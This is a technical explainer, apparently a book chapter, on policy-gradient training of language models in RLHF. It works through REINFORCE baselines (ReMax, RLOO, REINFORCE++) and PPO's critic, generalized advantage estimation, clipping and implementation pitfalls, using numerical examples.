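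*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) describes two ways around this. One is to relax the choice, for example by giving the reward model a blend of 60% "beach" and 40% "lake". This makes every step smooth, but the gradient is biased (wrong on average). The other is to keep sampling real text and estimate the gradient with REINFORCE, which is right on average but noisy. The classic pipeline samples, so most of the work on REINFORCE is about reducing the noise.

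### The policy gradient

The average score changes smoothly with the weights, even though the score of one sampled answer doesn't. If summaries with "beach" score 1.3, summaries with "lake" score 0.1, and the probability of "beach" is 0.6, the average is 0.82. Raising that probability to 0.601 raises the average to 0.8212. REINFORCE estimates the slope of this average with respect to the weights.

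Treat the whole answer $y$ as one action and leave the prompt out of the notation. With $R(y)$ for the penalised reward, the average is $J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$. The derivation uses the log-derivative trick: because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, the gradient of a probability can be written as $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. Then

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

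With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{255}$ possible answers of 50 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum on the left. The expression on the right is an average over answers that the policy generates, so we can estimate it from a few hundred samples. The method only needs a number from the reward model, so a score from a person or a computer program would work equally well.

*REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models as judges, points out that the first step of the derivation assumes the reward doesn't depend on the policy's weights. The KL penalty breaks this assumption, but the extra term it adds to the gradient averages to zero, so the training code can still treat the penalty as a constant.

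The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Each term is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would use to make that token more likely. REINFORCE can therefore be seen as fine-tuning the policy on its own answers, with each answer weighted by its reward. In SFT every answer has a weight of 1, and *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives this constant weight as a reason why SFT trains so stably.

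Token-by-token derivations give the same formula. Lambert's general version includes the probability that each action leads to a particular new state, but these probabilities drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the weights. With text, the new state is certain, since adding a given token to a sentence always gives the same longer sentence. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that treating partial answers as separate states is unnecessary when the reward model scores only complete answers.

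### Subtracting a baseline

Let $b$ be any number that doesn't depend on the sampled answer. Subtracting it from the reward changes the expected gradient by

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = b \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

$$= b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

so the baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average. The proof allows $b$ to differ between prompts. It was part of the method from the start: the name REINFORCE, which Williams coined, stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is $\nabla \log \pi$.

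An example with two answers shows how much noise a baseline can remove. Suppose answer A has a reward of 11, answer B has a reward of 10, and the policy samples each half the time. Increasing the log-odds of A raises A's log-probability at a rate of 0.5 and lowers B's at the same rate. The table shows the gradient estimate from a single sampled answer.

| Sampled answer | Slope of its log-probability | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of 10.5 |
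|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| B | −0.5 | −5.0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a baseline, sampling B makes B much more likely because its reward of 10 is positive. On average, the policy moves towards A only because sampling A produces a slightly larger update. A single gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 5.25, so it takes 441 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient. With the baseline, one sample of either answer gives the exact gradient.

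The average reward isn't always the best baseline. Minimising the variance gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\lVert\nabla \log \pi(y)\rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla \log \pi(y)\rVert^2\right]}$$

which gives more weight to answers whose log-probability is more sensitive to the weights. If A's probability is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the average reward is 10.2 and the best baseline is 10.8. The standard deviation of an estimate is 4.32 with no baseline, 0.24 with the average reward and 0 with the best baseline. The average reward thus removes nearly all the noise in this case. *On-policy RL With Optimal Reward Baseline* uses the variance-minimising baseline for language models, but most methods settle for some estimate of the average.

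### A running average of rewards

The baseline that takes the least computation is the average of all rewards so far in training. Ahmadian and colleagues describe it as a strong baseline with no parameters to train. It needs only one answer per prompt, and it keeps the gradient estimate unbiased as long as the average covers only earlier answers.

An average of past rewards is a weak baseline because it uses the same number for every prompt. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rewards within one small batch ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full pass through the data they still ranged from about −8 to 7.6. Some of this spread comes from the prompts, since an open request for a short story produces quite different scores from a question about the capital of New Zealand. Part of it may be the arbitrary offset between prompts that the Bradley-Terry loss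 leaves undetermined. The average also lags behind an improving policy because it includes rewards from much earlier versions.

### The reward of the greedy answer

ReMax, the method that Li and colleagues introduced, gives each prompt a baseline of its own. The policy generates one answer by ordinary random sampling and another greedily, by taking the most probable token at every step. The reward model scores both, and the advantage is the difference:

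$$A = R(y) - R(y_{\text{greedy}})$$

If the sampled summary scores 1.3 and the greedy one scores 0.9, the advantage is 0.4. The baseline rises as the policy improves, because the policy generates a new greedy summary each time.

The greedy answer depends on the prompt and the current weights but not on the random draws behind the sampled answer, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. Each prompt requires a second generated answer and a second reward model score. The policy doesn't train on the greedy answer, which is used only for comparison.

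Li and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers and positive rewards, the greedy baseline reduces the variance as long as the better answer has a probability of at most one half. Above that, it can increase the variance. Suppose the better answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.9, and the other has a reward of 0.1. The standard deviation of a gradient estimate is 0.06 without a baseline, 0.24 with the greedy baseline, and 0.22 with the average reward as the baseline. With either baseline, the estimate is noisier because almost all of the gradient comes from the rare samples of the worse answer.

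Li and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage in practice, because it slows training when the policy is close to over-optimising the reward model. That seems too optimistic. The noise depends on how concentrated the policy's probabilities are, which doesn't show whether the reward model still scores the answers correctly. The result is also limited, because a real prompt has far more than two possible answers and its best answer rarely has a probability above one half.

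### The other answers to the same prompt

In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) sample several outputs per input and compute each output's baseline from the rewards of the others. They trained a network to find short tours through 20 points (the travelling salesman problem) and reported that the method reached the same performance with less data. Ahmadian and colleagues later applied the idea to RLHF under the name RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out).

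For $k$ answers to one prompt, the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the mean reward of the other $k-1$:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Suppose four answers have rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 4.

| Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage | Distance from the group mean of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 | −1 |
| 0 | 2.67 | −2.67 | −2 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 |

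Each advantage is 4/3 times the distance from the group mean. This holds for any group, because the other rewards add up to $k\bar{R} - R_i$, where $\bar{R}$ is the group mean, and so

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{k\bar{R} - R_i}{k-1} = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)$$

Leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the policy samples the answers independently and the mean reward of the others therefore doesn't depend on that answer. The plain group mean includes the answer's own reward, which shrinks the expected gradient to $(k-1)/k$ of its true size for a group of $k$ answers, or three quarters for a group of four. The gradient's expected direction doesn't change, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

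A group of $k$ answers gives only a rough estimate of the policy's average reward for the prompt. If individual rewards have variance $\sigma^2$, the advantages have variance $\sigma^2 k/(k-1)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ if the average were known exactly. The variance is twice as large with two answers, a third larger with four and a seventh larger with eight, so most of the improvement in the baseline comes from the first few answers.

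RLOO needs at least two answers per prompt, but unlike ReMax it trains on all of them. More answers per prompt mean fewer prompts in a batch of the same size, so 1,024 answers cover 1,024 prompts with one answer each but only 256 with four. The answers to a prompt may also repeat one another, which Kool et al. (2020) avoid by sampling without replacement. Repeats matter less for a chatbot's long answers, which are seldom identical, than for short outputs, and RLOO in RLHF uses ordinary independent samples.

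### Normalising across the whole batch

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, return to one answer per prompt and compare it with everything else in the batch. Each token starts with the answer's score minus the KL penalties for that token and all later ones. The program then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation:

$$A^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

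where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method needs no extra sampling. It isn't purely a form of REINFORCE, since the update then uses PPO's clipped objective and can reuse each batch.

The estimate is slightly biased because each answer contributes to the mean and standard deviation used to normalize its reward. In a batch of 1,024, each answer's share is about a thousandth, and the bias disappears as the batch grows. The estimate is then unbiased up to a change of scale. Dividing by a constant standard deviation of 3 makes every gradient a third as long, which has the same effect as a smaller learning rate.

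Hu and colleagues criticise methods that normalise within one prompt's group, including GRPO and RLOO. Their proof of bias applies to dividing by the standard deviation of a small group, which GRPO does. It doesn't cover RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If three of four answers score 0, GRPO gives the fourth a normalised advantage of 1.73 whether it scores 1 or 100, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to that answer's lead over the group mean.

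Another of their objections does apply to RLOO. A group baseline rewards an answer for being better than the policy's other answers to the same prompt, when it should ideally be good in absolute terms. But the scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model have no reliable absolute meaning across prompts. Take the earlier group, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 4, and a group for another prompt with scores of −3, −5, −6 and −2. The gaps are identical, and RLOO gives both groups the same advantages. The mean of all eight scores is −1 and their standard deviation is 3.39, so batch-wide normalisation gives these results:

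| Prompt | Advantages, in the order above |
|---|---|
| First | 1.18, 0.59, 0.29, 1.47 |
| Second | −0.59, −1.18, −1.47, −0.29 |

The update makes the worst answer to the first prompt more likely and the best answer to the second prompt less likely. These errors cancel over many batches, by the same argument as in the baseline proof, but they add noise to each update. Even if the offset reflects a real difference between the prompts, it doesn't help here, because the policy doesn't affect which prompt it gets.

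Hu and colleagues also offer a version that deals with this. It samples several answers per prompt, subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. For the two groups above, it gives 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 and 1.26 both times. They recommend this version for complex tasks, such as multi-step reasoning with tools. For general chat, where they consider a variety of prompts more important, they recommend the version with one answer per prompt.

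| Baseline | Answers generated per prompt | Prompts covered by 1,024 generated answers | Unbiased | Adjusts to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 1 | 1,024 | Yes | No |
| Greedy answer (ReMax) | 2 | 512 | Yes | Yes |
| Other answers (RLOO) | 4 in this example | 256 | Yes | Yes |
| Batch mean and standard deviation (REINFORCE++) | 1 | 1,024 | Nearly, in a large batch | No |

### From a prompt to a weight update

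With RLOO and four answers per prompt, one round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts, for example 256.
2. Have the current policy generate four answers to each prompt by random sampling.
3. Score all 1,024 complete answers with the reward model.
4. Compute each answer's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, and subtract $\beta$ times the difference from its score.
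5. From each penalised reward, subtract the mean of the other three for the same prompt. The result is the advantage.
6. Multiply each answer's log-probability by its advantage, average over the batch and reverse the sign. This is the loss.
7. Backpropagate the loss through the log-probabilities only, treating the advantages as constants, and update the policy's weights.
8. Discard the answers and start again with the updated policy.

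Lambert shows that the sixth step takes two lines of code. One adds up the token log-probabilities of each answer, and the other multiplies each sum by its advantage. Only the gradient of this loss is meaningful. The loss value doesn't measure how well the policy is doing, so developers watch the average reward and the KL divergence instead.

Suppose the four answers with rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 4 are the only possible ones, each has a probability of 25%, and the policy has a separate adjustable log-weight for each. A gradient step of size 1 changes each log-weight by a quarter of that answer's advantage. The probabilities become 31%, 16%, 11% and 43%, and the average reward rises from 2 to 2.78. Real updates are far smaller, and they also change the probabilities of answers that the policy didn't sample, because the same network weights determine the probabilities of all answers.

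### Every token gets the same credit

RLOO and ReMax give every token in an answer the same advantage (*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, 2025). Suppose a summary of the dating post correctly mentions the beach and the cycling but wrongly calls the woman the poster's girlfriend of three years. If the summary's advantage is −0.5, the update makes all of its tokens less likely, including those about the beach and the cycling.

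This doesn't bias the gradient. Good summaries mention the beach too, and over many samples their positive advantages outweigh the undeserved penalty. But it takes many samples to identify which tokens lowered the reward, and the problem grows with length. Li and colleagues derive an upper bound on the variance of their estimate that is proportional to the square of the answer's length and inversely proportional to the number of samples. By that bound, answers twice as long could need four times as many samples for the same precision.

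Using one baseline for the whole response may hardly matter for summaries of about 50 tokens, but it matters more for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training such models often goes well for a long time and then collapses, just as the size of the gradient surges. The paper attributes the collapse to gradient variance, and in its experiments a separate baseline for each token kept training stable. PPO's critic also supplies a baseline for each token, but computes it differently.

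### Groups with equal rewards

If all four answers to a prompt score 2, every RLOO advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Exact ties are rare because the reward model can output any number, but near-ties have almost the same effect. Razin and colleagues identified this low reward variance as a cause of slow training.

Ties are common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets four equal rewards in 66% of its groups, nearly always because all four answers are correct. These groups contribute nothing to the gradient estimate, so about two thirds of the answers the program generates and scores are wasted. The estimate is still unbiased because the mixed groups compensate. In a group with three correct answers and one wrong one, for example, the wrong one has an advantage of −1.

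*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) proposes a way to learn from groups in which several answers are correct. It compares the gradient from each correct answer with the gradient from an expert's worked solution, and gives a bonus to answers whose gradients point in a similar direction. To save computation, it uses only the gradient at the model's output layer. The method requires expert solutions and favours answers whose reasoning resembles the expert's, so an equally sound but unusual solution could receive a smaller bonus.

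### Reusing old answers

The derivation averages over answers from the current policy. After one update, the answers in the batch come from a policy that no longer exists. Return to the two answers with rewards of 11 and 10, and suppose that the policy generated its samples when each had a probability of 0.5, and that an update then raised A's probability to 0.8. The true gradient is now $0.8 \times 0.2 \times (11 - 10) = 0.16$. The old samples, half of them A and half B, give

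$$0.5 \times 11 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 10 \times 0.8 = -2.9$$

which would push the policy away from the better answer. A baseline of 10.5 restores the right sign, but the estimate is then 0.25, more than half as large again as it should be. The baseline is no longer neutral either, since the proof relies on the current policy's probabilities adding up to 1.

Importance weights correct the error by multiplying each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Here the weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the estimate without a baseline becomes $1.76 - 1.60 = 0.16$, the correct value. For a whole answer, however, the weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If each of 50 tokens has become 5% more likely, the answer's weight is about 11.5, and a few such answers can dominate a batch.

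Plain REINFORCE uses each batch for a single update, so it trains on answers from the current policy. *On-policy RL With Optimal Reward Baseline* reports that doing this strictly makes training more stable in practice. But generating answers takes time, so developers have a reason to make several updates from each batch, and PPO's clipping is meant to make this safer.

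## PPO, its critic and its clipped update

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is REINFORCE with two additions. A second trained model, the critic, gives every token its own baseline, so tokens in the same answer can have different advantages. A clipped objective allows several updates from one batch of answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 two years later.

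### Predicting the reward still to come

PPO treats each token as a separate action. Before the policy picks token $t$, the critic reads the prompt and the answer so far and outputs a value $V_t$. This is its prediction of the total reward from that token to the end of the answer.

The critic has to predict the total reward still to come, averaged over all the ways the current policy might finish the answer. In the four-token answer used earlier to illustrate the KL penalty, the rewards were −0.40, 0.05, −0.50 and 4.35, with the last including the reward model's score. The reward still to come in that answer was therefore 3.50 before the first token, 3.90 before the second, 3.85 before the third and 4.35 before the last.

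Like the reward model, the critic is a language model with a single-number output. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts the two. The reward model stays frozen so that the training goal doesn't change, and only its score for the complete answer is used. The critic gives a usable value at every token, and it has to keep learning because its prediction depends on how the policy would continue the answer. Some developers attach the critic to the policy as an extra output, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Others, including Ouyang and colleagues, train a separate network.

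The proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged also applies to each token. $V_t$ depends only on the text before token $t$, so its product with the gradient of that token's log-probability averages to zero over the possible next tokens.

### From predictions to advantages

If the critic predicts 1 before a token and 1.5 after it, the token has improved the outlook by 0.5. Adding any reward $r_t$ that arrives at the token itself gives the one-step error:

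$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

The value after the last token is zero, because no reward remains. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these errors into an advantage:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

This is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later errors. The original formula also has a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes distant rewards count for less. Language model developers nearly always set $\gamma$ to 1, since the reward model scores the answer as a whole.

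Take an answer with three tokens, a final reward of 3 and no KL penalty.

| Token | Value before it | Reward | One-step error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.88 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward the answer received minus the prediction, such as $3 - 1 = 2$ for the first token. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage depends only on how the prediction changed at that token. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ average estimates that look different numbers of tokens ahead. For the first token, the estimates that look one, two and three tokens ahead are 0.5, 1 and 2. At $\lambda = 0.95$ their weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, and the weighted average is 1.88.

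### Bias against noise

Raising $\lambda$ makes the advantages less sensitive to errors in the critic but adds noise from the rest of the answer. Suppose that, for the earlier summary that wrongly calls the poster's date his girlfriend of three years, the critic predicts 0.8 until the policy writes that phrase and 0.1 from then on, and the final reward is 0.1. If the phrase counts as one token, then at $\lambda = 0$ it gets an advantage of −0.7 and every other token gets 0. At $\lambda = 1$, all the tokens before the phrase also get −0.7, although they are not part of the mistake. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 20 places before the mistake gets −0.25.

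The undeserved penalties at $\lambda = 1$ are noise that cancels over many samples, because other summaries with the same beginning will end better. A low $\lambda$ removes this noise if the critic is right, but it can mislead the policy if the critic is wrong. Suppose answers that use a certain word go on to earn an average reward of 2, and the critic predicts 1.5 before the word and 1 after it. At $\lambda = 0$ the word's advantage is −0.5 every time, so the policy learns to avoid a good word however many answers it samples. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage averages $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, which has the right sign. Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda = 1$ adds no bias even with a bad critic, and that a lower $\lambda$ adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate.

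$\lambda$ is harder to choose for long answers. With 50 tokens and $\lambda = 0.95$, the error at the last token, where the score arrives, has a weight of $0.95^{49}$, or about 8%, in the first token's advantage. With 1,000 tokens the weight is practically zero, so the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identifies this decay as one of two main causes of PPO's failure on long chains of reasoning, and proposes separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic.

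The critic needs its own $\lambda$ because GAE also supplies the critic's training targets. Each target is the token's advantage plus the critic's old prediction, and the critic minimises the squared difference between its new prediction and that target. In the three-token example, the targets are 3, 3 and 3 at $\lambda = 1$, but 1.5, 2 and 3 at $\lambda = 0$, where the critic learns mostly from its own earlier predictions. *VAPO* (2025), a PPO recipe for reasoning models, recommends $\lambda = 1$ for these targets.

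Many implementations also limit how far the critic's prediction can move during one batch. If the old prediction is 1, the target is 3 and the limit is 0.2, the critic's loss has zero gradient for that prediction once it passes 1.2. The limit is in units of reward, so 0.2 is stricter when scores range over ten points than when they range over one.

### The probability ratio

PPO's second addition deals with old answers. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that generated the batch, and $\pi$ the policy as it changes over several updates. For each token, the program computes the ratio

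$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A ratio of 1.3 means that the token is 30% more likely under the current policy than under the old policy, which generated it. The program replaces the old policy at each new batch, unlike the reference model used in the KL penalty, which stays fixed throughout training.

Multiplying the advantage by the ratio gives a per-token version of the importance weighting described in the last section. Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated updates with this product alone often change the policy destructively. They therefore maximise

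$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

averaged over tokens. With the usual limit of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip function turns any ratio above 1.2 into 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 into 0.8.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
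| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the token's probability |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the token's probability |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the top row, the token has a positive advantage and has already become 30% more likely. The smaller term is the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. In the next row, the token has a negative advantage but has also become more likely, perhaps because updates to other tokens raised its probability. Here the smaller term is $\rho_t A_t$, and its gradient pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when its probability has already risen more than 20% with a positive advantage or fallen more than 20% with a negative one.

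The evidence for the limit of 0.2 comes from small networks that learned seven simulated robot tasks from scratch. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with a limit of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The result explains where 0.2 came from, but it is weaker support for using 0.2 on text, because a language model starts out far more capable than those networks.

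### What clipping leaves unlimited

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio past the limit, but it doesn't keep the ratio within it. A clipped token contributes no gradient to bring its ratio back, and updates from other tokens can move the ratio further. In an earlier study of the code OpenAI released with its 2019 work, Huang and colleagues found that after the first two epochs of training, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.23 with OpenAI's original optimizer and from 0.40 to 1.81 with the PyTorch version of the same optimizer.

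A limit on each token is also only a weak limit on the whole answer. In the last section's example, 50 tokens that each became 5% more likely made the answer 11.5 times as likely, though each token's ratio was only 1.05, well below the limit of 1.2. If each token became 20% more likely, the answer would be about 9,100 times as likely. Exact importance weighting would give such answers enormous weights. PPO avoids these by using a separate ratio for each token, which introduces some bias.

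Rare tokens reach the limit after a smaller increase in probability. PPO stops pushing up a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%, while one that starts at 50% can reach 60%. This can hold back unusual but useful steps. Lambert describes several later changes aimed at these problems. DAPO, a 2025 training system for reasoning models, raises the upper limit to 1.28. CISPO caps the ratio itself but keeps every token's gradient. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios, with default limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. The 5% example above would be far outside those limits.

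### One update per batch

At the first update on a batch, the current policy is still the old policy, so every ratio is 1, both terms in the objective equal $A_t$, and clipping has no effect. The gradient of the ratio is $\rho_t \nabla \log \pi$, which equals $\nabla \log \pi$ when $\rho_t = 1$. PPO that makes only one update per batch before sampling new answers is therefore REINFORCE with a critic.

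According to Lambert, developers often run PPO on language models with a single update per batch, and typically use one to four. The open Tülu 3 models were trained with four passes over each batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but with only one at 405 billion to keep training stable. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch.

Clipping doesn't always keep PPO stable when it makes several updates per batch. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 2 to 16 updates per batch. The policy's choice of tokens either became almost deterministic or grew steadily more random. Both problems lessened when PPO instead made one update on the whole batch. This changed the number of updates as well as the amount of data per update, so either change could explain the improvement.

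The ratio can also differ from 1 at the first update because large systems often generate the next batch while still training on the current one, so the answers come from the previous version of the model. These systems also use different software for generation and training, which can give the same token slightly different probabilities.

### One round of PPO

The following steps use the settings that Huang and colleagues chose in 2024 for summarising Reddit posts.

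1. Draw 512 posts from the SFT dataset.
2. Have the policy generate 53 tokens for each post, and cut each summary off at its first end marker.
3. Score the summaries with the reward model. Give any summary without an end marker −1 instead.
4. Compute every token's log-probability under the policy and the reference model, and store the policy's figures as the old probabilities.
5. Give each token a reward of −0.05 times its log-ratio, and add the score at the last token.
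6. Run the critic over the summaries, and compute advantages and critic targets with $\lambda = 0.95$.
7. Whiten the advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
8. Update the policy with the clipped objective and a limit of 0.2, and update the critic with its squared error.
9. Repeat the eighth step three more times on the same batch, recomputing the ratios and predictions but keeping the old probabilities, advantages and targets fixed.
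10. Discard the summaries and return to the first step.

Training ends after a million summaries, or about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates. The dataset has only 116,722 posts, so the policy generates eight or nine summaries of each. Clipping can affect three of the four updates in each batch.

The total loss includes the critic's error, weighted by 0.1. This weight matters most when the policy and critic share a network, because the critic's gradient then also changes the policy. Schulman and colleagues call the weight irrelevant in their robot experiments, where the two networks were separate.

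### Starting the critic

Huang and colleagues initialize the critic with the reward model's weights, as Stiennon and colleagues did. These weights were already trained to judge summaries, which should make the first advantage estimates more useful.

The reward model has only learned to score complete answers, though. In the example summary from the section on fitting the reward model, the early tokens scored about −5 and the end marker scored 0.65. If a critic started with those predictions, a final reward of 0.65 would exceed its prediction by about 5.5 points at the start of the summary but by only 0.4 just before the end. The first updates at $\lambda = 1$ would therefore favour the early tokens, whatever they were. Whitening would not fix this, because it subtracts the same mean from every position.

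This seems to work for short summaries, since the best of these policies beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, but it doesn't work for long reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* identifies the critic's biased starting point as the other main cause of failure, and *VAPO* reports that answers became much shorter and worse. Both papers fix the problem by first training the critic alone on answers from the starting policy, and updating the policy only once the critic's predictions are reasonable.

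OpenAI's 2019 code used a simpler method. According to Huang and colleagues, it set the weights of the critic's output layer to zero, so every prediction began at 0. At the start, such a critic neither helps nor harms training.

### Unfinished answers

OpenAI's 2019 code also gave a fixed reward of −1, but to continuations with no full stop between their 16th and 24th tokens.

A reward of −1 for unfinished answers discourages them only if finished answers score higher than −1. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model gave scores of −3.4 and −4.0 to two example summaries from a 1-billion-parameter SFT model. A policy that started with scores like these would at first get a higher reward by never finishing. Two examples can't show how common such scores were, and the trained policies did learn to end their summaries. Still, a developer should compare the penalty with the starting policy's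 scores before training.

If the same token serves as both padding and end-of-sequence marker during SFT, the SFT loss excludes the marker along with the padding, and the model never learns to stop. A large share of the policy's answers are then unfinished when reinforcement learning begins.

### Whitening

Whitening the advantages keeps the size of the updates steady as rewards change during training. It also removes any constant error in the critic's predictions. Suppose three tokens have true advantages of −1, 0 and 1, but the critic's predictions are all 2 points too low. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimates are 1, 2 and 3, and the update pushes up the probability of all three tokens. After whitening, the estimates are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. However, whitening also magnifies tiny differences when every advantage in the batch is close to zero.

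Some programs also whiten the rewards by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and then adding the mean back. Huang and colleagues found that whitening the rewards made summaries shorter and less often preferred, although summaries of the same length were preferred about equally often with and without it.

Whitening may explain why the summaries became shorter. If every summary has 30 tokens, with a reward of 3 on the last token and 0 on the others, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54. Whitening turns each 0 into $(0 - 0.1)/0.54 + 0.1 \approx -0.09$, which penalizes the policy for every extra token. If the average reward were negative, the same formula would reward the policy for each extra token.

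### Dropout, temperature and the optimizer

A second reason to turn off dropout is that it makes log-probabilities vary at random, which changes the probability ratio. A log-probability difference of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.22 before any learning, which is enough to clip a token with a positive advantage. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off in all three training stages.

The sampling temperature can cause a similar mismatch. Dividing the network's outputs by a temperature of 0.7 before sampling makes likely tokens more likely. The program has to do the same division when it computes log-probabilities, or it trains a different policy from the one that generated the answers. In an informal test by Huang and colleagues, leaving the division out made the KL divergence rise faster and the results get worse.

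The same study traced a subtler problem to Adam, the standard optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients plus a small constant, and early in training this constant has much less effect in PyTorch's version than in the TensorFlow version OpenAI used. With identical settings, PyTorch's first updates were larger, and clipping affected 2.0% of tokens instead of 0.46%. The small version of GPT-2 performed about the same either way, but the largest one had spikes in KL divergence with PyTorch's version. A high clip fraction, the share of tokens that clipping affects, is therefore a useful early sign that updates are too large.

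### How a bad critic shows itself

A policy can stop improving for many reasons, so developers check the critic separately. The usual measure is explained variance, which compares the critic's errors with the spread of the rewards it had to predict. Writing $G$ for the reward still to come at each token,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

Suppose the true totals are 3, 1, 0 and 4. Predictions of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 3.5 have an explained variance of 0.9. A critic that always predicts the same number has an explained variance of 0. Predictions of 0, 4, 3 and 1 give −2.6, and subtracting them makes the gradient noisier than subtracting nothing. An error that is the same for every prediction doesn't affect explained variance, and whitening removes it.

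In practice, a critic's explained variance can start far below zero. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with a critic of the same size. In one run, an untrained critic's explained variance began at −33.6 and was below zero at 30 of the 58 logged steps. At −33.6, the variance of the advantages is nearly 35 times that of the rewards. In another run, they trained the critic in advance, and its explained variance never went negative and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also differed in their tasks and rewards, so the advance training may not account for the whole gap.

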